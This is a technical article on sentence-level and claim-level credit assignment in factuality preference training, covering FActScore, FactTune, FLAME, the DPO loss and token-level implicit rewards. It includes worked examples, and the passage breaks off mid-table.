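# Sentence-level and claim-level credit assignment in factuality preference training

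## What a whole-answer preference label does to each sentence

Factuality preference training fine-tunes a language model to state fewer falsehoods. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts these probabilities using pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better ("chosen") answer more probable relative to the worse ("rejected") one. The better answer is the one with the smaller share of false statements.

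A response-level preference label applies to the whole answer. Long answers are rarely entirely true or entirely false, so the chosen answer usually contains some errors and the rejected answer some true statements. Training on these labels still treats every sentence of the chosen answer as good and every sentence of the rejected answer as bad. It skips credit assignment, the task of deciding which parts of an answer deserve its reward or penalty.

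### Claims, precision and F1@K

Comparing the accuracy of two answers requires a unit to count. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, count atomic facts, or claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. They found the sentence too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A sample biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) contains such a mixed sentence, which says that Ma was born in 1951 in Paris and is a renowned flutist. The city is correct, but the year and the instrument are wrong.

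Each claim then goes to a checker, human or automatic, who compares it with a source of knowledge such as Wikipedia. The verdict is "supported" or "not supported", which is a little different from true or false, since a true claim that Wikipedia omits comes out as unsupported. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

Using this measure, human annotators scored biographies by InstructGPT at 42%, by ChatGPT at 58% and by the search-assisted PerplexityAI at 71%. Annotation cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator that uses language models to split the text and verify the pieces. The methods below all depend on automatic checkers of this type because training needs thousands of scored answers.

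Precision has an obvious weakness. A model can score 100% by stating the single fact it is surest of and stopping there. F1@K corrects for this by adding a recall term. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the definition in common use, which they took over from an earlier checker named SAFE:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with a score of zero when the evidence supports no claim at all. $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as full recall. Take $K = 10$. An answer with one claim, correctly supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, and its F1@10 is only 0.18. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.8, full recall and an F1@10 of 0.89.

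$K$ is set by convention. Song and colleagues set it, for each type of prompt, to the median number of claims that the tested models made. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects this as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. Published formulas also differ. The recall formula printed in *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) counts all claims in the numerator, supported or not, so an answer could raise its recall by adding false claims. F1@K scores are comparable only when they use the same $K$ and the same numerator.

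### FactTune and FLAME

Two early methods turned such scores into training data, and later work on credit assignment takes them as its response-level baselines.

In FactTune, the method of Tian and colleagues, the model first writes several answers to each prompt, ten per person for biographies and six per question for medical questions. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims, and a smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Every two answers to the same prompt then form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer, and only pairs with tied scores are discarded. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set could supply up to 13,320 pairs without human labelling.

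A second variant needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question ("What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"), a model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. The idea is that a model's answers tend to vary more when it has not learned the relevant fact.

Both variants cut errors in biographies. With Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate example answers) gave 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts per biography. The Wikipedia-based variant gave 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect, which raised precision from 70% to about 90%. The confidence-based variant reduced errors just as far but lowered the number of correct facts to 11.3. Because training and testing used the same score, Tian and colleagues had people check a sample of answers from the older Llama-1 model.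 The human ratings for biographies rose from 58% to 85%. Whole-answer labels can therefore improve a model's accuracy considerably, at least when the training and test prompts are of one narrow kind.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to general instructions, many of which, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon, don't call for facts. FLAME prompts the model itself to identify the instructions that do, such as a request for a short history of coffee. For these, the model writes four answers, and a checker scores each by its share of correct claims. FLAME then pairs only the best answer with the worst, and drops the pair if the answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. The final model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, trained on 4,211 such pairs mixed with 18,603 pairs for instruction following.

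In a pilot study for FLAME, Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer more accurate answers, written with the help of retrieved documents, over its own unaided answers. It scored 23.5% precision on biographies, against 41.6% for a model trained on pairs drawn entirely from its own answers. They attribute the lower score to the retrieved facts being new to the model, because training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to hallucinate. FLAME therefore takes both answers in each factuality pair from the model being trained, and its supervised stage also uses the model's own answers wherever an instruction needs facts.

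On biographies, FLAME reached 47.9% precision, compared with 42.3% for the same two-stage training without attention to facts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced this gain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but not the claimed parity in helpfulness. Most of the 5.6-point gain came from the supervised stage. With that stage and no factuality pairs, precision was already 46.3%. The pairs added 1.6 points on biographies and 3.9 to 4.8 points on two broader sets of questions. These smaller gains are a better measure of what response-level pairs contributed to FLAME.

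### The DPO loss, sentence by sentence

FactTune and FLAME both train with direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Before DPO, the usual procedure was to fit a separate reward model to the preference data and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, with a penalty for straying from where it started. That starting point, a frozen copy of the model, is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best model under this objective has a known form. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a reward $r$, it is

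$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference, and no separate reward model is necessary. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and

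$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for the log-ratio of an answer. The loss on one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $m$ the margin. The quantity $\beta\rho(y)$ is the implicit reward, meaning the reward that DPO has in effect learned for the answer. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen answer rises above that of the rejected one.

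A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, each given its prefix (the prompt and everything written before that part). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, write this out for an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\rho(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(s_i), \qquad \rho(s_i) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}.$$

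Each sentence's log-ratio is likewise the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The loss depends only on the total across sentences, so a given change in that total has the same effect whichever sentence or token it comes from.

The gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change the model's parameters $\theta$, follows in two steps. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The gradient of $m$ is $\beta$ times the gradient of the two sums, from which the reference model drops out because it is frozen. Multiplying the two gives

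$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\sum_{t \in y_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t \mid \text{prefix}) \;-\; \sum_{t \in y_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t \mid \text{prefix})\right),$$

with $t$ running over tokens. Training steps in the opposite direction to the gradient. Every token of the chosen answer therefore gets a push upward with weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and every token of the rejected answer gets a push downward with the same weight. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the token belongs to a true statement.

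The weight changes from pair to pair and over time. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the margin is zero and the weight is $\beta/2$. The weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and approaches $\beta$ when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. But within a pair, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, all tokens of both answers share one scaling factor. Their probabilities can still change by different amounts, because the gradient of each token's log-probability differs. For example, a token's probability has little room to rise if the model is already almost certain of that token.

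DPO gives every token in the sum a weight of one, so a longer answer carries more total weight. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this as a cause of DPO's bias towards long answers. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides the sum by the answer's length. This gives the two answers equal total weight, but a false sentence within an answer still counts for as much per token as a true one.

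### A worked example

This invented example uses a preference pair partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, as in FLAME. The chosen answer, A, has four correct sentences and one wrong one. The rejected answer, B, has two correct sentences and three wrong ones.

| Sentence | Verdict | Log-ratio | Push from DPO | Push that factuality calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | correct | 1 | up | up |
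| A2 | correct | 2 | up | up |
| A3 | correct | 1 | up | up |
| A4 | correct | 0 | up | up |
| A5 | wrong | 3 | up | **down** |
| B1 | correct | 1 | down | **up** |
| B2 | correct | 1 | down | **up** |
| B3 | wrong | −1 | down | down |
| B4 | wrong | 0 | down | down |
| B5 | wrong | −1 | down | down |

The log-ratios of A add up to 7 and those of B to 0. The margin is $0.1 \times (7 - 0) = 0.7$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7)$, about 0.40. The weight on every token is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.7)$, about 0.033, down from 0.05 at the start of training. DPO pushes three of the ten sentences the wrong way, A5 up and B1 and B2 down.

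Sentence A5 is false, but its log-ratio of 3 means that the model now gives it about 20 times the probability that the reference model did. That increase contributes 0.3 of the 0.7 margin and so lowers the loss. If A5 had stayed at a log-ratio of 0, the margin would be 0.4 and the weight on every token would be higher, at about 0.040. Learning A5 has therefore also weakened the push against the false sentences in B, the rejected answer. B1 and B2 have become more probable, as they should, but together they reduce the margin by 0.2 and so raise the loss.

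How often this happens depends on how far apart the two answers are. If both have the same number of sentences, and a share $P_w$ of the sentences in the chosen answer and $P_l$ in the rejected answer is correct, then the share of sentences that DPO pushes the wrong way is

$$\frac{(1 - P_w) + P_l}{2} = \frac{1 - (P_w - P_l)}{2}.$$

For A and B the gap is 0.4 and the share is 30%. With a gap of 0.1, the share rises to 45%, which is close to chance. FactTune keeps every pair with unequal scores, even when the gap is narrow. FLAME pairs the best of four sampled answers with the worst, which gives the widest gap available. FLAME also tried keeping every pair with a gap of at least 0.2. This increased the number of pairs from 3,315 to 5,126, but precision on biographies only rose from 44.9% to 45.0%. The result is consistent with the extra pairs carrying a weaker signal, but a single comparison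 can't rule out other reasons, such as the extra pairs repeating the same prompts.

The formula also shows why response-level training works at all. In the example, DPO pushes four correct sentences up and two down, and one wrong sentence up and three down. As long as the chosen answers are more accurate than the rejected ones, the pushes favour correct sentences on balance, and some of the mistaken pushes should cancel over many pairs. FactTune's results are consistent with this. It is still unclear how much the remaining noise reduces accuracy.

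In an extreme case, making true statements less likely can cancel the whole benefit of preference training. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model on a small collection of documents and then applied DPO, with reference answers as the chosen answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In about two thirds of the pairs, the rejected answer was factually right and differed from the reference only in length or wording. Ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy, but a version that reversed the preference on those pairs did. This shows that making true statements less likely is a problem in practice, though the comparison bears only partly on credit assignment, because the rejected answers in those pairs were right as a whole and the improved version also cancelled differences in style and added a penalty to protect correct answers.

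Researchers have proposed four remedies, all of which need judgments about parts of an answer or a substitute for those judgments. Masking, which Gu and colleagues use, removes the chosen answer's wrong sentences and the rejected answer's correct sentences from the loss, so the loss would not directly raise or lower the probability of A5, B1 or B2. Relabelling, which Huang and Chen use alongside whole-answer labels, marks each sentence as good or bad by itself, so A5 would count as bad even though it is in the better answer. Weighting multiplies the log-ratios by graded numbers. *2D-DPO* (2024) uses scores for each segment to set how strongly the loss affects it, while *GAW-PO* (2026) keeps between none and all of the usual penalty on each rejected token. Pairing leaves the loss unchanged and changes the data, using chosen and rejected texts that share a prefix and differ in a single sentence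 or claim.

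## Whether response-level DPO already assigns credit to individual tokens

DPO pushes every token of an answer in the same direction, but after training the log-ratios differ from token to token. These differences might already amount to credit assignment. Over many pairs, false statements could end up with lower log-ratios than true ones, even without sentence labels. Masks and sentence labels would then add little for the effort they require.

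### Writing as a series of single-token choices

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue on theoretical grounds that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens. The original derivation of DPO treats the whole answer as one action with one reward, whereas this paper treats each token as a separate action. At step $t$, the model picks a token $y_t$ given the prefix $h_t$, and appending that token gives the next prefix, $h_{t+1}$. Each token has a reward $r(h_t, y_t)$, which may be zero, and the sequence ends when the model emits its end-of-text token. Preferences still follow the Bradley–Terry model, but an answer's reward is now the sum of its token rewards.

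A token's own reward is only part of what matters, because each token also affects everything after it. Let $V(h)$ be the value of a prefix, meaning the total reward that the best model can expect from there to the end, less the penalty for straying from the reference model. A finished answer has a value of zero. The best model then chooses tokens with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h_t,y_t) + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

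This has the same form as the formula for whole answers. The reward now includes the value of the prefix that the token leads to, and $V(h_t)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did before. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} = r(h_t,y_t) + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

The left side is the token's implicit reward. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward. This sum is the token's advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better the token did than expected. A token that introduces an error should have a negative advantage, because it lowers either the immediate reward or the expected future reward.

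Summing over the $n$ tokens of an answer makes almost all the values cancel. Each $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the first and the last, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r(h_t,y_t) - V(x).$$

The remaining term $V(x)$ cancels between the two answers to a prompt, which leaves exactly the ordinary DPO loss. The derivation changes the interpretation of DPO but not the training procedure.

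Theorem 1 of the paper concerns which token rewards a model can express in this way. Two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ count as equivalent if

$$r'(h_t,y_t) = r(h_t,y_t) + \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the prefix. The added terms cancel along an answer just as the values do, so equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same best model. The theorem states that every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In principle, then, DPO could find the best model for a reward that pays for each true statement and charges for each false one. This is a result about what a model can represent. How close training comes depends on the preference data, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge.

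### The altered job offer

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model assigns credit to individual tokens by applying DPO to Pythia 2.8B, using summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, the writer of the post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 in an interview, had been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers planted two errors in a correct summary, an offer of 250,000 and a management position, and coloured each token according to its implicit reward. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary. The job title stood out even though the wrong salary came before it.

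Rafailov and colleagues read examples by eye and did not compute a score over a large set of errors. They call the analysis qualitative and recommend a larger study. The task is also easier than recalling facts, because the post in the prompt contradicts both errors, whereas a model writing a biography has to rely on what it learned in training. Another problem is that an offer of 250,000 is a surprising continuation. If training simply makes a model's predictions more sharply peaked, improbable tokens lose probability relative to the reference model whether they are true or false. A control with equally surprising but accurate wording would have helped to distinguish this effect from credit assignment.

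The paper's other experiment gives weaker support. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% when it used five beams and GPT-4 was the judge. That fits the theory, which holds that the partial answers the trained model finds probable are those likely to lead to good answers. But more beams produced much longer and worse summaries, and beam search can also help models without preference training.

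### Averaging over many pairs

A numerical example illustrates the simpler argument, that mistaken pushes cancel over many pairs. Suppose two answers have four sentences each, every sentence is independently correct with probability one half, and the answer with more correct sentences becomes the chosen one. Ties, which make up 70 of every 256 cases, are excluded. In the remaining pairs, the two answers together still contain four correct sentences on average, and the chosen answer has on average $280/186$, or about 1.5, more correct sentences than the rejected one. The chosen answer therefore averages about 2.75 correct sentences and the rejected answer about 1.25.

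| Sentences per pair, on average | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | 1.25 | 2.75 |

On average, DPO pushes 2.5 of the eight sentences, about 31%, the wrong way. But it raises the probability of correct sentences more than twice as often as it lowers it, and does the reverse for wrong sentences. If the same claim appears in several independent pairs, the pushes accumulate, and the chance that most of them go the wrong way falls from 31% with one pair to 11% with nine and about 2% with 25. Finer labels would not change the average direction here, but they would reduce the noise, so training would need fewer pairs to reach the same result.

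The noise grows with answer length. For answers of $N$ sentences, the chance of a tie is $\tau = \binom{2N}{N}/4^N$, and the average gap in the share of correct sentences among the remaining pairs is $\tau/(1-\tau)$. This gap is 0.38 with four sentences and 0.14 with 20. With 20 sentences, DPO therefore pushes 43% of sentences the wrong way, and a claim has to appear in roughly eight times as many pairs as with four-sentence answers for the same reliability.

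The pairs also have to be independent, but pairs that share an answer are not. FactTune compares each of ten sampled biographies with the other nine. If the most accurate one contains a false sentence, DPO pushes up the probability of that sentence in all nine of its pairs. Only other biographies that make the same false claim and lose their comparisons can outweigh this.

More data doesn't always help, because the average push on a claim depends on whether the answers containing it usually win, and the claim's truth matters only as far as it affects that. Suppose a model correctly writes where a composer studied, then tends to continue with her teachers and dates, which it mostly guesses. Such an answer has one true sentence, one with a 50% chance of being correct, and two with a 10% chance each. Against the ordinary four-sentence answers above, it wins 25% of comparisons, loses 44% and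 ties the rest. Once ties are dropped, the true sentence is in the rejected answer 64% of the time, so more pairs of this kind only make the downward push on it more certain.

False claims can similarly go uncorrected. If every sampled answer repeats the same mistake, it appears equally often in preferred and rejected answers, and the upward and downward updates to its probability roughly cancel. In both situations, sentence labels would change the direction of training as well as its noise. The averaging argument is therefore sound when errors are scattered at random, but weaker when they cluster by topic or recur in all of a model's answers.

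### What an answer's total leaves open

The main theoretical objection is that a response-level label constrains only the total log-ratios of the two answers. In the earlier worked example, the sentences of the chosen answer had log-ratios of 1, 2, 1, 0 and 3, and the last sentence was false. Log-ratios of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1 would give the same total and the same loss, but the model would have learned to avoid the false sentence only in this second case.

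The equivalence behind Theorem 1 allows an even larger shift. Let $\Phi(h_t)$ be minus the reward that the answer has collected so far, and zero once the answer is complete. Adding the $\Phi$ terms then cancels the reward of every token except the last, which receives the sum of all the rewards. Rewarding each true sentence as it is generated is thus equivalent to grading the complete answer at the end, and we can't tell the two schemes apart from preferences between complete answers.

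Equivalent rewards share a single best model, and so a single set of log-ratios, which narrows this ambiguity a little. If the labels determined the total reward of every possible answer to a prompt, they would also determine the log-ratio of each token, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one after every prefix. But a training set contains only a few answers per prompt, and many models with different token rewards fit them equally well. The model that training reaches depends on the optimizer and on how changes for one text affect others. Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable model exists but doesn't show whether a few thousand pairs are enough to find it.

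### True sentences with negative rewards

Even an ideally trained model's implicit reward would include the change in expected future reward, so it would not measure truth alone. In a simple example, each answer has two sentences, the reward is 1 for a correct sentence and −1 for a false one, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model starts with one of two true sentences, A or B, each half of the time. Its second sentence is correct 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

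Unrolling the formula for the best model gives the value of a prefix as $V(h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}]$, where $R$ is the reward still to come when the reference model continues. For the two openings,

$$V(\text{A}) = \log(0.1\,e + 0.9\,e^{-1}) \approx -0.51, \qquad V(\text{B}) = \log(0.9\,e + 0.1\,e^{-1}) \approx 0.91,$$

and the value of the prompt is about 1.43. The implicit reward of A is therefore $1 - 0.51 - 1.43 = -0.94$, and that of B is $1 + 0.91 - 1.43 = 0.48$. The best model opens with A only about 20% of the time, down from 50%, although A is true.

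Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. It makes sense for a developer who wants fewer false statements in total, since errors tend to follow A. The same reasoning could justify steering a model away from the composer's studies, even though this would lose a true statement. But anyone who uses implicit rewards to identify false sentences will be misled. A low score on a true sentence doesn't by itself show that DPO has assigned credit badly, and a test of its credit assignment has to allow for this.

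### Token rewards in trained models

Measurements on trained models are mostly unfavourable to DPO, but several use very few examples. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with its own method, DPO-BMC, which edits the rejected answer into a better one and puts extra weight on the tokens that differ. The paper plots both methods' token rewards for one held-out pair of answers to a request to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. DPO's rewards were nearly uniform, although it gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, such as a "13" in the rejected answer. DPO-BMC gave the words "descending order" more reward and penalized the wrong tokens more effectively.

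Jiang and colleagues also report an average reward margin of 0.74 for DPO-BMC and 0.54 for DPO on a larger held-out set. The chosen answer received the higher reward in 73.6% of pairs with DPO-BMC and 72.2% with DPO. Both results are based on each answer's total reward, which could improve without any change in how the reward is divided among tokens, so they don't support the claim about uniform rewards.

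Their ablation is more informative, because if DPO already concentrated on the decisive tokens, extra weight on the tokens that differ between the two responses should add little. On the original pairs, the extra weight raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 61.3% to 62.5% in question answering and from 48.3% to 48.8% in mathematics. On the edited pairs, where the differing tokens are more likely to be the decisive ones, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.1% in question answering and from 49.1% to 49.6% in mathematics. DPO evidently leaves some room for better credit assignment, but not much.

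Jiang and colleagues also found that during DPO training on the edited pairs, the first token of a wrong span tended to have a low probability, while the tokens after it had much higher ones. Once an answer has started on a wrong name, for example, the rest of the name is easy to predict. Useful credit for an error would then fall mainly on its first token, and averaging over a sentence would dilute it. But these were raw probabilities, and the reference model may show the same pattern, so the finding isn't evidence that DPO has learned where errors start.

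Another common criticism is that DPO assigns implicit reward to tokens that carry no content. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) mentions "punctuation and line breaks" and cites *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues name line breaks in their discussion, and their main illustration is a single problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Line breaks there received large rewards in both the correct and the incorrect solution, while key amounts such as 7 and 133 dollars received little. The DPO loss does little to prevent this, because a line break that earns the same reward in both answers cancels out of the margin, so its reward can change without affecting the loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute the noise to early training, because the highest-scoring tokens early and late in training overlapped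 by only 56%, but a ranking can become stable without becoming accurate.

Chen and colleagues also tested DPO's token rewards by using them to train another model with reinforcement learning. They compared the result with training on a reward model that gives each answer a single score. Both reward models learned from the same preference pairs. If DPO's token rewards contain useful credit, they should do better than the single score. The researchers also tried their own reward model, Q-RM, which is a separate network that scores each token and learns from the same whole-answer labels.

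| Reward used in training | Mathematics, PPO | Mathematics, REINFORCE | Factuality, PPO | Factuality, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 46.7% | 48.6% | 0.680 | 0.669 |
| DPO's token rewards | 48.0% | 47.6% | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| Q-RM's token rewards | 52.6% | 53.3% | 0.681 | 0.681 |

PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms. The mathematics columns show average accuracy on two benchmarks, and the factuality columns show a learned reward model's evaluation of answers to reading questions. In mathematics, DPO's token rewards did better than the single score under one algorithm and worse under the other, while Q-RM did clearly better under both. Whole-answer labels therefore seem to contain usable information about individual tokens in mathematics, but DPO's log-ratios seem to miss most of it.

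DPO's token rewards scored highest on factuality under REINFORCE, ahead even of Q-RM, but this is weak evidence in DPO's favour. Under PPO, the three rewards score almost the same. The gaps in the factuality columns are also all smaller than the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07 that Chen and colleagues report for scores averaged over factuality and two other criteria.

Token rewards can also be badly wrong on text unlike the training pairs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into database queries. When the training answers contained only the query, the average implicit reward of one model's own outputs kept rising during DPO while their accuracy peaked and then fell. The share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one of these, a wrong token that never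 occurred in the training data had an exceptionally high implicit reward. When the training answers also contained written reasoning steps, the reward tracked accuracy much better. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) treats a high log-ratio, the quantity that serves as a token's implicit reward, as a typical sign of overconfidence in poor text when it appears in a rejected answer.

### The same claim in other words

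The averaging argument assumes that training updates to a claim add up even when answers word it differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a reason to doubt this. They compared implicit reward models, which score an answer by its log-ratio, with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

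In the main controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were four handwritten responses that agreed, and the rejected answers were four that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02. Guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models ranked almost all the paraphrases in the wrong order.

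Razin and colleagues trace this to competition between tokens. Probabilities at each position add up to one, so making one token more probable takes probability away from the alternatives, including synonyms. Holding the internal representations fixed, they show that a training step can lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one but shares few tokens with it. They also prove that an implicit reward model trained on single-token answers stays at 0.5 accuracy on unseen tokens.

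Eight handwritten answers are an extreme case. In a broader comparison using six models of one to eight billion parameters trained on general chat data, explicit reward models usually did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code. The implicit models' weakness seems specific to changes in wording.

This matters for factuality because a wrong birth year can appear in many different sentences. Lowering the probability of one may barely affect the others, or may even make them more likely. Razin and colleagues scored only complete answers, so applying their result to single claims is an inference. If it does apply, masking would not remove the problem, because a masked DPO loss is still computed from the log-ratios of particular tokens.

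Another of their experiments shows that a model can have accurate implicit rewards and still generate wrong answers. The model learned to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start, with 99% accuracy on new examples, but it never generated a correct route. Similarly, a DPO model could have lower log-ratios on false sentences than on true ones and still write the false ones often, if they were probable enough before training.

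### A test that would decide the matter

A direct test would start with a model trained by ordinary DPO on response-level factuality labels. Annotators would mark each sentence in a set of new answers as true or false. Researchers would compute each sentence's log-ratio and count how often a false sentence scores below a true one from the same answer. A rate near 50% would mean that DPO has assigned no useful credit within answers, while a rate close to that of a model trained with sentence labels would mean that finer labels add little.

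The test would need the reference model's own probabilities as a baseline, because models tend to be less certain of what they get wrong and the test should measure only what DPO adds. It would also need two controls. Scoring paraphrases of each sentence would show whether the scores follow the claim or the wording. Comparing a true and a false version of an answer's last sentence, after the same prefix, would remove the effect of later text. Nothing follows either version and both start from the same value, so in an ideally trained model their implicit rewards would differ only by the rewards of the two sentences themselves.

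Suitable data already exist in mathematics. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) had human annotators mark the erroneous spans in model-written solutions, including unsupported factual claims, wrong calculations and invalid inferences. They marked each error separately, choosing the smallest clause or equation that makes the error understandable. The paper then makes a token-level comparison between its own detector and process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. DPO's log-ratios could be evaluated in the same way with little extra work.

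No published study appears to have run this test with response-level DPO and labelled factual errors. The closest substitute is to compare training on the same pairs with and without a mask, which measures whether finer labels help but can't show how DPO assigns credit without them.

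## Turning verdicts on claims into labels for sentences and tokens

Masks, sentence labels and token weights apply to particular stretches of an answer, but a checker's verdicts apply to claims, which are often reworded from the answer. Suppose an answer about Marie Curie contains the sentence "She was born in Warsaw and won the Nobel Prize in Literature." A checker can't look up "she", so it needs two separate claims that name her, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", which is true, and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature", which is false. The loss acts on the tokens the model wrote, and neither claim matches them word for word.

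### From sentences to claims and back

In Huang and Chen's pipeline, a program first splits the answer into sentences. GPT-3.5 then extracts the claims in each sentence, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, and writes a search query for it. A retriever returns the three closest Wikipedia passages, in at most two rounds of searching, and GPT-3.5 decides whether they support the claim. Because claims are extracted one sentence at a time, each verdict can be assigned to its sentence without a separate matching step.

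Labelling units smaller than a sentence requires finding the words that express each claim. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) looks for the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both the claim and its sentence, with gaps allowed. It then puts the claim's reward on the token where the claim ends. This should work for the Warsaw claim, which ends with the same words in both versions, but a heavily reworded claim could match the wrong text.

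*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead has GPT-4o copy out the exact words behind each claim. Rules then correct common errors, such as matching a claim from a later clause to an earlier mention of the same name in the sentence, or failing to trace a claim back to the pronoun it was rewritten from. The procedure discards claims that it can't match to a span of text. It matched about 98.3% of claims during training, though this figure includes any claims matched to the wrong span.

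Lists are still hard to divide among claims. The FARCA prompt splits "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer" into three claims. The chemist claim gets the first six words, while the other two get one word each. If the first item in such a list were false, the penalty would also apply to the person's name.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) narrows the penalty further. A language-model evaluator copies out the smallest piece of text responsible for each error, such as a wrong number or name, and string matching finds the tokens that overlap it. Those tokens count as false, and the tokens of supported claims count as true. All other tokens are neutral, including the rest of a false claim. A token that falls under both labels counts as false. If the evaluator can't isolate the error, all of the claim's tokens count as false.

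### One sentence, three units

The table shows what happens to the Curie sentence if training rewards text labelled good and penalizes text labelled bad.

| Unit | Rewarded | Penalized | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence (all claims must be supported) | nothing | the whole sentence | nothing |
| Claim span | "She was born in Warsaw" | "won the Nobel Prize in Literature" | "and" |
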